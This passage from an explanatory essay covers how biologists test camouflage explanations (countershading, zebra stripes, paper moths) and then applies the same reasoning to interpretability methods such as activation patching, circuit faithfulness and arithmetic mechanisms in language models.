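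Cuthill and colleagues used the same method as the earlier worked example to calculate both patterns for a cylinder lying with its end towards the sun at three in the afternoon in Bristol, on each date of the trial. They printed the patterns in a green that would match a bramble leaf to a blue tit's eyes, rolled the paper into tubes 2.5 centimetres long, hid a mealworm in each and pinned the tubes to brambles. They set out about 1,100 tubes in fourteen batches, each with seven colour schemes, and picked the tube for each leaf at random. They began checking the tubes an hour after setting out the last one, before the sun had moved far.

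| Colouring | Survived in shade or under cloud | Survived in direct sun |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient calculated for cloud | 92% | 77% |
| Gradient calculated for sun | 78% | 91% |
| Plain dark green, matching a leaf | 80% | 63% |
| Two greens with a sharp boundary | 62% | 67% |
| Plain, average shade of the cloud gradient | 75% | 52% |
| Plain, average shade of the sun gradient | 43% | 41% |
| Plain light green | 27% | 31% |

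The order of the first two rows reverses between shade and sun, as it did for the fish in Sumner's tanks. In shade, birds took 8% of the tubes with the right gradient and 22% of those with the gradient for sun. In direct sun, they took 9% of the tubes with the right gradient and 23% of those with the gradient for cloud, a difference that only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Cuthill and colleagues analysed the two gradients together, the reversal was very unlikely to be due to chance.

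The plain tubes in average shades rule out the possibility that a gradient helps only by making the prey darker or lighter overall. The two-tone tubes did worse than plain dark green ones in the shade and about as well in the sun, which justifies the doubts about earlier experiments. The reversal is the hardest result to explain in any other way. If the gradients had worked by breaking up the outline, or by putting the right green on top, there would be no obvious reason for their order to depend on the sun. Some other difference between sunny and cloudy days, such as how hungry the birds were, can't explain the reversal either, because it would affect both gradients alike. The light on each tube also explained survival better than the day's weather did.

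Paper tubes have no skin to burn and no body temperature to control, so protection from ultraviolet light cannot have helped them. Comparisons between species lack this advantage. One found that the shading of 114 species of ruminants, the group that includes deer and cattle, broadly follows their light environment, with a steeper change from dark to pale in species that live in the open or nearer the equator. Animals also most need protection from the sun in those places, so the pattern fits both explanations. The paper tubes show that cancelling shadows can save an animal from birds, but they can't show how much of a real deer's colouring is due to this effect.

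Cuthill and colleagues say they would "definitely not" take their results as support for Thayer's view that this mechanism explains why countershading is nearly universal. In direct sun the pattern works well only if the animal lines itself up with the sun, because otherwise one flank is brighter than the other. Nobody had tested whether caterpillars turn to follow the sun through the day, and doing so would leave them less time to feed. If a countershaded species lives in the open and does not line up with the sun when predators are about, its pale belly must have another function. The best-supported version of Thayer's discovery is therefore narrower than the one he published in 1896. Countershading can conceal a solid body from birds when the pattern suits the light and the animal's posture, but this needs to be shown separately for each species.

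### Whose eyes to use

People are convenient observers because they follow instructions. In *Establishing the behavioural limits for countershaded camouflage* (2017), volunteers searched a screen for a caterpillar-like solid among flattened, folded shapes resembling leaves. All the objects had similar colours and outlines, so shading was the only reliable clue. A bird in a wood might instead notice a caterpillar by its colour or outline.

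Penacchio, Lovell and Harris (2018), in *Is countershading camouflage robust to lighting change due to weather?*, also tested people, using simulated sunny and cloudy scenes. Volunteers took longest to find the target when its countershading suited the light. When the countershading didn't suit the light, they found the target about as easily as a plain one. The birds in Bristol had responded similarly, at least in the shade, where targets with the wrong gradient did no better than plain dark green ones.

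People and birds may not agree in other cases. Cuthill and Troscianko point out that birds see ultraviolet light, so an insect that looks hidden to a person may stand out to a bird. Birds are also less sensitive to contrast than people are, so they may miss a marking that a person notices. People can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well camouflage works against birds.

Allen warned that ornithologists tend to see a bird's underside as white, even in shadow, because they know it is white. He also thought they confused beauty with visibility. He found that a blue jay on evenly lit snow showed up no more than a robin would, though people call it conspicuous because it looks splendid there. Its blue matched the shadows of trees almost exactly, but he added that this did not prove the blue was there to hide the jay.

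Using real predators creates a different uncertainty, because a mealworm may survive when the bird fails to see it, or when the bird sees it but is wary, full or uninterested. Sumner's penguin experiment could show that a predator that hunts by sight is more likely to miss mosquitofish that match their tank. But penguins have no evolutionary history with mosquitofish, so they did not shape the fish's ability to change colour.

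### Real prey or paper

Artificial prey let a researcher change one feature at a time, but the results also depend on the prey chosen for comparison. *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?* (2025) tested warning colours with black artificial caterpillars that contained bitter quinine and green ones that did not. The black ones survived better. An earlier study of the same question had found a clear difference only when it counted prey as eaten if they had disappeared entirely. The 2025 paper attributes the discrepancy to the earlier study's green caterpillars, which matched the trees so closely that many of them also survived, reducing the measured advantage of the warning colour.

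Paper animals also lack behaviour. Researchers in Bristol pinned the tubes to face the sun, whereas a real caterpillar would have had to turn towards it.

Troscianko, Wilson-Aggarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Camouflage predicts survival in ground-nesting birds*, avoided these problems by following real nests and measuring the camouflage as the main predators would see it. Plovers and coursers run from an approaching predator and leave their eggs exposed, and their clutches were more likely to survive when the eggs' contrast matched that of the surrounding ground. Nightjars stay on the nest, and the match between the parent's plumage and the surroundings mattered instead, so a trial with paper eggs alone would have been misleading about them.

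The weakness of the nest study is that the birds chose their own nest sites. An experienced parent might choose a better-matched site and also be better at avoiding predators for other reasons, so some of the survival attributed to camouflage could be due to experience. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the match themselves, for instance by altering the ground around randomly chosen nests, and make sure that the alteration itself did not attract predators. Studies of real and artificial prey therefore work best together. The nest study shows that camouflage is associated with survival among real prey in the wild, and experiments with artificial prey show that changing the colouring is enough to change the number of attacks.

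### One place or many

Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, combined several of these methods to study the peppered moth, which has a pale form and a dark one. Using models of birds' vision, they found that the pale form matches lichen more closely. They then put out artificial moths of both forms in unpolluted woodland, where the pale ones had a 21% higher survival rate. This agrees with the standard explanation of why dark moths became common when soot blackened the trees and rare again when the air improved. The same explanation predicts that dark moths would survive better in sooty woodland, so a researcher who tested only one wood could have concluded that either form was better camouflaged, depending on the wood.

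The choice of site can also affect which predators attack the prey. Cuthill and colleagues needed many attacks within about an hour, before the light changed, so they worked in parks and picnic areas where people often feed the birds. These sites were suitable for testing whether countershading depends on the light, but the attack rates are a poor estimate of how often birds find caterpillars elsewhere, because birds used to scraps may search more boldly and in different places.

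Repeating a trial in the same park would make its result more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds elsewhere. In Australian Geographic's *Colour or camouflage?*, researchers who ran a much larger experiment write that "results from a single place tell us about that place". They put out the same kinds of paper moth at sites on six continents.

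## Measure how much each explanation covers

Birds overlook countershaded prey in the right light, and patches at the edge of a moth's wings help hide it. Two of Thayer's mechanisms are therefore real, but these results don't show how many animals each one conceals. Thayer put that number at "most" in 1896 and "practically all" in 1909.

### How often and how strongly

In *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?* (1997), the philosopher John Beatty called disputes of this kind issues of "relative significance". They arise when biologists have good evidence for several theories about the same set of cases but disagree about how much each explains. Each side can accept that the other's mechanism is possible.

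*Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick, 2024) describes how such disputes usually go. Researchers find one explanation and assume that it covers every case. When somebody proposes another, they argue first about whether it can happen, then about whether it does, and finally about how often. For example, in 1963 the biologist Ernst Mayr called geographic separation "the almost exclusive mode of speciation among animals". Theorists had begun to show that one species could split into two without a geographic barrier, but only under narrow conditions. Models from the 1980s relaxed those conditions, and genetic methods later identified real examples. Biologists then argued about how often each process occurs, and began to lose interest before they had settled the question, which Kovaka and Novick think is typical. But by then they had learned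 a good deal about which conditions favour each process.

Learning about a second mechanism can also make biologists less sure of explanations they already had. Once they realised that a pale belly might simply save pigment, they could no longer assume that a given pale belly was there to cancel a shadow.

Beatty doubted that the proportions themselves were worth knowing, because they are accidents of evolutionary history and can change. Deaven, in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, discusses his example of two causes that biologists believe explain 55% and 45% of cases, when the true figures are the other way round. She replies that even this correction is useful, because the proportion gives a starting probability for the next case. But an error this small will seldom change a decision. If a test favours the first cause by four to one, a researcher who initially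 gives that cause a 55% probability ends at 83%, and one who starts at 45% ends at 77%. A larger error, such as Thayer's, matters more. After the same test, a researcher who starts at 95% ends at 99%, and one who starts at 5% ends at 17%.

Deaven also separates how often a cause operates from how strong it is. Camouflage could be the main thing keeping one moth species in ten alive, or a slight help to all ten, and "camouflage is important" would describe both. How often a cause operates also depends on which cases are counted. Species split without a barrier much more often among fish in lakes full of close relatives than among living things in general.

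### Five explanations for zebra stripes

Only the three living species of zebra have the stripes that Thayer thought would hide them from a lion about to spring. The other wild members of the horse family are plain or have thin stripes on the legs. In *The function of zebra stripes*, Caro, Izzo and colleagues (2014) used this variation to compare five explanations. They scored the stripes on seven species and twenty subspecies from photographs, then measured how much each animal's range overlapped with the conditions each explanation requires.

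| Explanation | What should go with stripes | What Caro and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Woodland, where stripes might match trunks and branches | No consistent link |
| Confusing or deterring predators | Lions and spotted hyenas | Links with rump and leg stripes among species, none among subspecies |
| Cooling | Hot climates | No link |
| Social signals | Larger groups | No link |
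| Protection from biting flies | Tsetse flies, or long spells of weather that suits horseflies | Links with all seven measures of striping among subspecies |

This looks like complete coverage for flies, but the comparison between species supports it much less clearly. Of the six measures that Caro and colleagues could test, only the number of belly stripes had a statistically significant link with flies. With only seven species, though, the analysis could easily miss a real link.

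The simplest result is that all three zebras overlap more with tsetse flies than any of the four other species do, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If stripes and flies were unrelated, the three striped species would still rank highest by chance one time in 35. The zebras also overlap more with lions than any of the others do, so this result can't separate the two explanations. Caro and colleagues also found that striping evolved only once in the family. The three zebras probably inherited it from a common ancestor, which makes them closer to one case than three.

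The fly explanation had more chances to fit the data than its rivals. No maps of horsefly numbers exist, so Caro and colleagues instead counted consecutive months with temperatures of 15 to 30 °C and moderate humidity. This gave twelve versions of the measure, from one month to twelve, and for each part of the body they used the version with the strongest link to striping. Temperature had six versions and woodland had one. Choosing the best of twelve made a lucky match more likely, as Thayer's search for matching backgrounds did, though the versions overlap too much to count as twelve separate tries. The link between belly stripes and tsetse flies avoids this problem because it used a single map and was far too strong to be this kind of luck.

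Caro and colleagues also gave each factor an "importance score" between 0 and 1, and horseflies scored 0.87 for face stripes. To calculate this, they fitted statistical models with every combination of factors, weighted each model by how well it performed, and added up the weights of the models that included horseflies. The score measures the support for including horseflies in the model, not the share of the striping that horseflies caused.

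### What a lion can see

Melin, Kline and colleagues tested concealment more directly in *Zebra Stripes through the Eyes of Their Predators, Zebras, and Humans* (2016). They passed photographs of zebras through filters that imitate the eyesight of lions and spotted hyenas, and estimated how far away these animals can make out the stripes. The stripes are hard for them to see beyond about 50 metres in daylight and 30 metres at twilight, so at those distances they are unlikely to break up the zebra's outline or pass for tree trunks.

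Ireland and Ruxton (2025), in *Zebra stripes*, object that stripes too fine to see blend into grey, which may itself be hard to spot. They add that a plain grey coat would do the same, so this would not explain the stripes. The result also has little bearing on Thayer's own version, in which the critical moment comes when the lion is a few metres away and can easily see the stripes. The zebra's habits are better evidence against him, because zebras are noisy and do not freeze or hide when predators are near.

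*Zebra stripes, tabanid biting flies and the aperture effect* (2020) describes another finding as the most damaging to the idea that stripes confuse predators. Across 40 study sites in Africa, lions kill more zebras than expected from the number of zebras there. Unlike McAtee's stomach-content data, these figures take account of how many prey animals were available. But like his, they compare different species, and lions may simply prefer zebras. The finding rules out stripes as a very effective defence, but lions could still kill more zebras than expected if stripes saved one in ten of those they would otherwise have caught.

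### Horses in striped coats

Researchers could test the fly explanation by changing the stripes without changing the animal. In *Benefits of zebra stripes*, Caro, Argueta and colleagues (2019) dressed seven horses at a Somerset farm in black, white and striped coats, in random order for half an hour each, and counted the horseflies that landed. Far fewer landed on the striped coat than on either of the others. If only the amount of white mattered, the striped coat should have attracted a number of flies between the numbers on the other two.

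The horses' heads were bare, and flies landed on them at about the same rate whichever coat the horse wore. This control suggests that the flies still came to the horses in striped coats and were put off only when they got close. The trial also had weaknesses, since the coats were made of different fabrics and the people counting the flies knew what the experiment was meant to show.

Flies landed on the live zebras 0.26 times a minute, about three quarters less often than on the horses, where they landed 1.08 times a minute. They also circled the zebras less, 1.11 times a minute against 2.25. With only three zebras, the difference in circling was not statistically significant, and Caro and colleagues concluded that stripes have no effect at a distance. Taken at face value, though, the averages show about half as much circling and about half as many landings each time a fly circled, so both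 contributed equally to the drop. The bare heads are better evidence than the circling rates that stripes have no effect at a distance.

The zebras defended themselves against flies with behaviour as well as stripes. They flicked their tails 112 times a minute, against 43 for the horses, and sometimes ran away from the flies. The observer saw flies probe the skin for blood 239 times in 11 hours of watching horses, but never in 5.3 hours of watching zebras. The stripes and the behaviour together produced that difference.

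How stripes deter flies is still unclear. On video, flies slowed steadily before touching a horse but not before touching a zebra, which they often bumped into. *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?* (2023) acknowledges that not knowing the mechanism can make a claim about function less credible. Thayer had the opposite difficulty with countershading, because he understood the optics long before anyone had shown that countershading saved animals' lives.

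### Nineteen features of a zebra

Ireland and Ruxton accept that protection from flies has the best evidence of any explanation, but they doubt that it explains the stripes zebras actually have. They listed nineteen questions, most about particular features such as the width of the stripes, the striped mane and the belly, and judged how well each explanation fits. The table counts their verdicts.

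| Explanation | Fits or possibly fits | Unknown | Fits poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from biting flies | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Cooling | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Concealment | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| Confusing a pursuer | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Signal to other species to form a herd | 18 | 0 | 1 |

The fly explanation has some serious problems. Spots and checks keep horseflies off about as well as stripes do, so flies do not explain why zebras are striped all over. Many flies bite the legs and belly, where some zebras have few stripes or none. Other African grazers live among the same flies but have no stripes. Caro answered that zebras have short hair and catch dangerous diseases from flies. Ireland and Ruxton reply that several of those diseases are dangerous to domestic horses but mild in zebras, and that the hair may be short because long hair would blur the stripes.

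They also point out that much of the evidence comes from European flies, which have no history with zebras. In trials in Tanzania, Caro found no clear difference between zebra and wildebeest hides, and wild zebras there swished their tails more than the animals around them did. But in Kenya, stable flies preferred to land on impala hides. The three-quarters reduction in Somerset is therefore a poor guide to how much stripes help a zebra in Africa.

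Ireland and Ruxton's own explanation scores highest in the table. They propose that stripes make zebras easy for wildebeest and other grazers to find, so that the species can gather into safer mixed herds. It fails only on the last question, whether it has supporting data, and nobody has tested it. Its score of 18 out of 19 is also less impressive because Ireland and Ruxton knew the features beforehand. They count wide stripes on the hindquarters as a possible fit because they are visible from far away, and narrow stripes on the face because several remain visible close up. Thayer used two skies in the same way to explain the peacock and the pronghorn. An explanation can be compatible with nearly every feature even if nobody has shown that it accounts for any of them.

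A fair test would check a new prediction. Researchers could put out striped and plain grey model zebras and see which ones wildebeest join when lions are nearby. The fly explanation predicts that wildebeest would join both kinds equally often.

### Paper moths in twenty-one woods

Camouflage and warning colours both work for moths, so the useful question is where each works better. For *Global selection on insect antipredator coloration* (2025), Medina, Exnerová and colleagues pinned 15,018 paper moths to trees at 21 sites on six continents. Each moth carried a mealworm for birds to take. A third of the moths were brown, a third had the orange and black of many distasteful insects, and a third were turquoise and black, an equally conspicuous but much less common combination. The brown was a fine checkerboard of orange and black with the same average colour as the orange moths, so the two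 differed in how visible the pattern was to birds.

Over eight days at each site, birds attacked 3,247 of the moths, or 21.6%. No colour did best overall, and how well each one did depended on the place.

| Condition at the site | What happened |
|---|---|
| Birds took a large share of any prey on offer | Orange moths were at up to 50% more risk than the others at first |
| Many local butterflies and moths had warning colours | Orange moths were at about 20% less risk at first |
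| Many local butterflies and moths were camouflaged | The risk to brown moths rose faster from day to day |
| Bright light | Brown moths lost some of their protection, while orange ones changed little |
| Closeness to the equator | No effect on which colour did better |

The birds' appetite for prey had the largest effect. Medina and colleagues measured it by pinning up mealworms without moths, and they suggest that birds facing strong competition for food are more willing to try prey that looks dangerous. The advantage of camouflage shrank as birds learned what to look for, especially where they already had plenty of practice at finding camouflaged insects.

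The 15,018 moths make the rates at each site fairly precise. But testing the effect of a condition that varies from site to site means comparing only 21 sites, which also differ in many other ways. The mealworms were all edible, so the orange moths' warning colour was false. Medina and colleagues repeated the trial with bitter mealworms at one Czech site, where attacks fell over the days instead of rising. Their conclusions about truly distasteful moths elsewhere are inferences.

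An average over all the sites would hide most of this. Suppose 90% of brown moths survive in dark woods and 70% in bright woods, while 80% of orange moths survive in both. A researcher who tests equal numbers of dark and bright woods will find that both colours average 80%. One who tests three dark woods for every bright one will find that brown moths average 85% and orange moths 80%. Both results are correct, but they depend on the choice of woods as much as on the moths.

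We also can't work out from these results how common each strategy should be. Medina and colleagues cite estimates that about 15% of Finnish caterpillars, 8% of adult butterflies and moths and under 3% of birds have warning colours. Those shares depend on how well the colours work, but also on how many species can make or obtain a poison.

### When mechanisms overlap

Each paper moth had one colour scheme, so every death could be assigned to one of the three schemes. Measuring each mechanism's contribution is harder when two operate in the same animal, as with the zebra's stripes and tail, or in the same network.

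Suppose a behaviour occurs in 80% of trials. Removing mechanism A leaves 50%, removing B leaves 60%, and removing both leaves 10%. Together they account for 70 points, and something else produces the last 10. But A's share depends on the order of removal, because removing A lowers the rate by 30 points if B is still present and by 50 if B is already gone.

| Order of removal | Effect of A | Effect of B | Total |
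|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 70 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 10 = 50 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 70 |
| Average of the two orders | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Removing each mechanism separately gives effects of 30 and 20 points, which leaves 20 of the 70 points unassigned. Either mechanism can supply these 20 points when the other is missing, so averaging over the orders gives half of them to each. Economists call each mechanism's resulting share its Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the method in 1953 as a fair way to divide what several partners earn together.

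The average always adds up to the right total and treats the two mechanisms alike. It is most informative when the order matters little, because 40 points then means roughly the same thing in every situation. It can also be a sensible summary when someone has to divide the whole effect, for instance to decide which mechanism to study first.

With only two mechanisms, the order of removal never changes which one ranks higher. In the example, A leads B by 10 points whether one compares their effects when each is removed first or when each is removed second. Deaven makes the first comparison when she ranks causes, which is why her method doesn't require the effects to be additive. With three or more mechanisms, the order can change the ranking. If A and C can replace each other completely, removing A alone does nothing, so A looks less important than a minor mechanism B. Once C is gone, A may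 look like the most important.

The average can also conceal how the mechanisms work together. In each of these three systems, A gets 40 points and B gets 30.

| Share of trials with the behaviour | A and B can replace each other in part | A and B act separately | A and B mostly need each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A removed | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B removed | 60% | 50% | 20% |
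| Both removed | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Someone who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know which system they have. Removing A alone reduces the behaviour to 10% in the third system but leaves it at 50% in the first, and a researcher who had seen only the division into 40 and 30 would not know why.

Sometimes the overlap comes only from the choice of units. Suppose stripes prevent three quarters of fly bites and tail-flicking prevents three quarters of the rest. Out of 100 bites, either defence alone leaves 25 and the two together leave about 6. Stripes therefore prevent 75 bites on an animal that keeps its tail still but only 19 on one that flicks it, even though the proportion they prevent is three quarters in both cases. Saying that stripes cut bites to a quarter is then simpler and more accurate than giving them a share of the total.

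The safest practice is to report all four percentages along with any division of them, and to run enough trials to measure the overlap. Measuring the overlap takes more data than measuring a single effect, because errors in all four percentages add to its error. With 100 trials in each condition, the 20-point overlap in the example has a margin of error of about 17 points. With 50 trials, the margin is about 24 points, which is too wide to tell the first system from the second.

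## Run the same tests inside a neural network

Caro and colleagues could put a striped coat on a horse but could not remove a zebra's stripes. Researchers who study neural networks can remove any component, run the network again on the same input, and then put the component back. They have far more control than a field biologist, so most of their difficulties are in interpreting the results.

### Copying values from one run into another

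Ablation shows whether a network needs a component, but it can exaggerate the component's importance. If a neuron's output normally stays close to 5 and a researcher sets it to 0, later layers receive a value that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

*Activation patching* reduces this problem by copying internal values from one run of the network into another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find the parts of language models that do arithmetic. They ran a model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its internal values. Then they ran it on another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's output with the one saved from the first. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries information the model uses to choose its answer. Hunter did something similar when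 she gave a stuffed fox the colours of a skunk.

Those two problems differ in the first number, the second number and the operation, so a patch between them cannot show what kind of information the component carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used pairs of sums that differed only in the first number. If a patch between such sums changes the answer, the component must carry information about that number.

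Researchers can also use patching to test a whole circuit. They can replace the values outside the circuit with values from another prompt (the text given to the model), instead of with zeros or averages.

### What a faithfulness of 0.9 means

The usual measure of success is *faithfulness*, the share of the network's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

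The score typically measures how much more weight the network gives the right answer than a particular wrong one. The full score comes from the intact network, the ablated score from a network with every component neutralised, and the circuit score from a network in which only the circuit still works normally. Suppose these are 5.0, 1.0 and 4.6. The circuit then recovers 3.6 of the 4.0 points that the working components add, so its faithfulness is 0.9. The ablated score is the baseline. If it had been 3.0, the same circuit would have recovered only 1.6 of 2.0 points, and its faithfulness would have been 0.8. Faithfulness is negative when the circuit scores lower than the ablated network, and it exceeds 1 when the components outside the circuit were, on balance, lowering the full score.

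Nikankin and colleagues used a slightly different score and measured a faithfulness of 0.96 for an arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, a freely available Meta model with 8 billion weights. They tested only problems the model had answered correctly, which is common practice, so the figure doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

A high value shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task under the chosen kind of ablation, but not that it is the only such circuit. If a network has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a researcher who keeps one and ablates the other will measure a faithfulness of 1.0, whichever route they keep. If each route instead handles half of the prompts, only a circuit that contains both will score well, and a researcher could easily mistake that circuit for a single mechanism. In May 2026 two groups of researchers reported evidence of both problems in real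 networks.

### One circuit with several mechanisms

A standard search for a circuit estimates how much each connection in the network affects the answer to each prompt, averages these estimates over all prompts, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. The search returns one circuit even if the network handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by running the search on an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

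| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and boxes are useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It is largely a combination of the other two, though you couldn't tell this from its high faithfulness. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither.

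A researcher wouldn't mix addition with boxes by accident, so Rai and colleagues also looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter, then found a circuit for each version and tested it on others. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion. They counted a circuit as failing only if it performed worse than the other version's own circuit by more than random variation would explain.

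| Task | Pairs tested | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Mary and John go to the store, and John gives an apple to … (Mary) | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes: the key is in box D and the rose in box C, so box D contains the … (key) | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

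Each pair was tested in both directions, making 272 tests in all. The circuits failed 100 of them, or 37%. The failure rate varied by task, from 22 of 42 tests for names to none of 18 for repeated sequences. Three quarters of the pairs come from the boxes task, so the total mostly reflects that task. Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

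A circuit's failure to transfer in only one direction is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, plus something more. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence, but even their circuits overlapped considerably. Typically, 45% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both, compared with about 55% for the other pairs.

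Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups before the search, by which connections matter for each prompt. In the seven clearest cases, the sorting mostly separated the two versions without using any labels. In the rest, the circuits from these groups did not consistently separate the versions better than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore detect an obvious mixture but may miss a subtle one.

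### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task equally well. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that handles the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. They set everything outside the circuit to zero, which is a demanding test because no information can leak in from average values. They measured how often the circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, instead of using the faithfulness ratio. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

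Circuit A had 1,158 connections and circuit B had 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the network. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those that either used. On other common test tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Another search method produced different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it examined components, and yet another did so when they changed the names in the sentences.

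These results are strong evidence against the assumption that each task has a single circuit that any good search will find. They are weaker evidence that the network normally uses many separate circuits side by side. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A but nothing else, the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, although 93% of B's connections were still in place. B can do the task alone, but it did not make up for the loss of A. B may depend on the few connections it shares with A, or it may work only when the rest of the network is switched off.

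A and B also overlap more than chance predicts. They shared 96 connections despite the penalty, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Across twenty searches, 7,382 connections appeared at least once and only 11 appeared every time. If each search had picked its 3% of the network at random, practically none would be expected to appear in all twenty. Using those 11 connections alone, the network chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, but their results fit at least as well with a small core plus a large set of other connections that varies between searches.

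They then reduced the core to three connections, which were 86.7% accurate by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none mattered.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three connections, the search found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task. It did find good circuits when they split the sentences by which name came first. They take this as evidence that even the core is dispensable. But within each half the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, without identifying who gave what to whom. Testing each circuit on the other half would help rule this out.

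The number of circuits that count as equally good also depends on the standard, and fewer qualify when they have to match more of the network's behaviour. With one of the other search methods, the least similar pair of circuits for the names task overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the network's probabilities for every possible next word.

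### Two routes from 36 + 59 to 95

Addition is a useful case because several groups have studied it in overlapping sets of models and described it differently. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and what is in effect a memorised fact, that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be quite rough, since anything from 91 to 99 would give the same answer.

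When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying a one from the units to the tens, as children learn to do at school, but neither route does this. Models learn to explain arithmetic from human explanations in their training text and learn to do arithmetic separately, so their explanations need not match their methods.

The component for 6 and 9 also works where no sum is visible. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995, because the journal's volumes count from a year ending in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the component does what its label suggests. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the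 prompts they tried.

### One algorithm or many rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add with a single algorithm, called the Clock after a method found earlier in much smaller networks. The model represents a number as a position on several circles and along a straight line. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On a circle with a hundred positions, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, which add to 342°, the position of 95. The large circle would be enough if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The small circles help to tell them apart, since odd and even numbers, for example, are on opposite sides of the circle with two positions.

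Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this description in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B by patching. They calculated a number's internal values from the circles and the line, copied them into another run, and compared the effect with that of copying the real values. For addition in GPT-J, the calculated values had 86% of the effect of the real ones. For multiplying by 1.5, they had only 66%, so the model probably uses some other information about numbers for that task. A description fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The evidence is stronger for the circles than for the algorithm, because the researchers traced the algorithm's individual steps mainly in GPT-J.

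Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. Instead, they say, each model relies on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make certain answers slightly more likely. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. That figure is weaker evidence than it suggests, because they drew up the types of rule after looking at the neurons and accepted a match of about 60%. As with Cott's headings, most cases will fit somewhere if the list of rules is long enough.

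The researchers also made predictions that could have failed. For each problem, they ablated neurons whose rules applied to it and, as a comparison, the same number of neurons whose rules did not. As predicted, accuracy fell much further when they ablated the neurons whose rules applied. Another prediction failed. They had suggested that the model makes mistakes when too few rules apply, but on average more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right.

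The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is one rule in the bag, and it also marks one position on the circle of ten. Ablating it should cause errors on particular sums under either account, so ablation cannot decide between them. It is more useful to test whether such neurons form a general adding device that the model can apply to new kinds of problem.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated this with questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle internally, so it could reach February by moving six places round that circle. It could also get there by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. To tell which method it used, they copied the relevant internal values from the question about months into an ordinary addition problem.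 If the model had moved round a circle of months, the copied values should not have distinguished a sum of 2 from a sum of 14. In more than 60% of these cases, the model gave the ordinary sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 also gave different numbers, although both lead to September.

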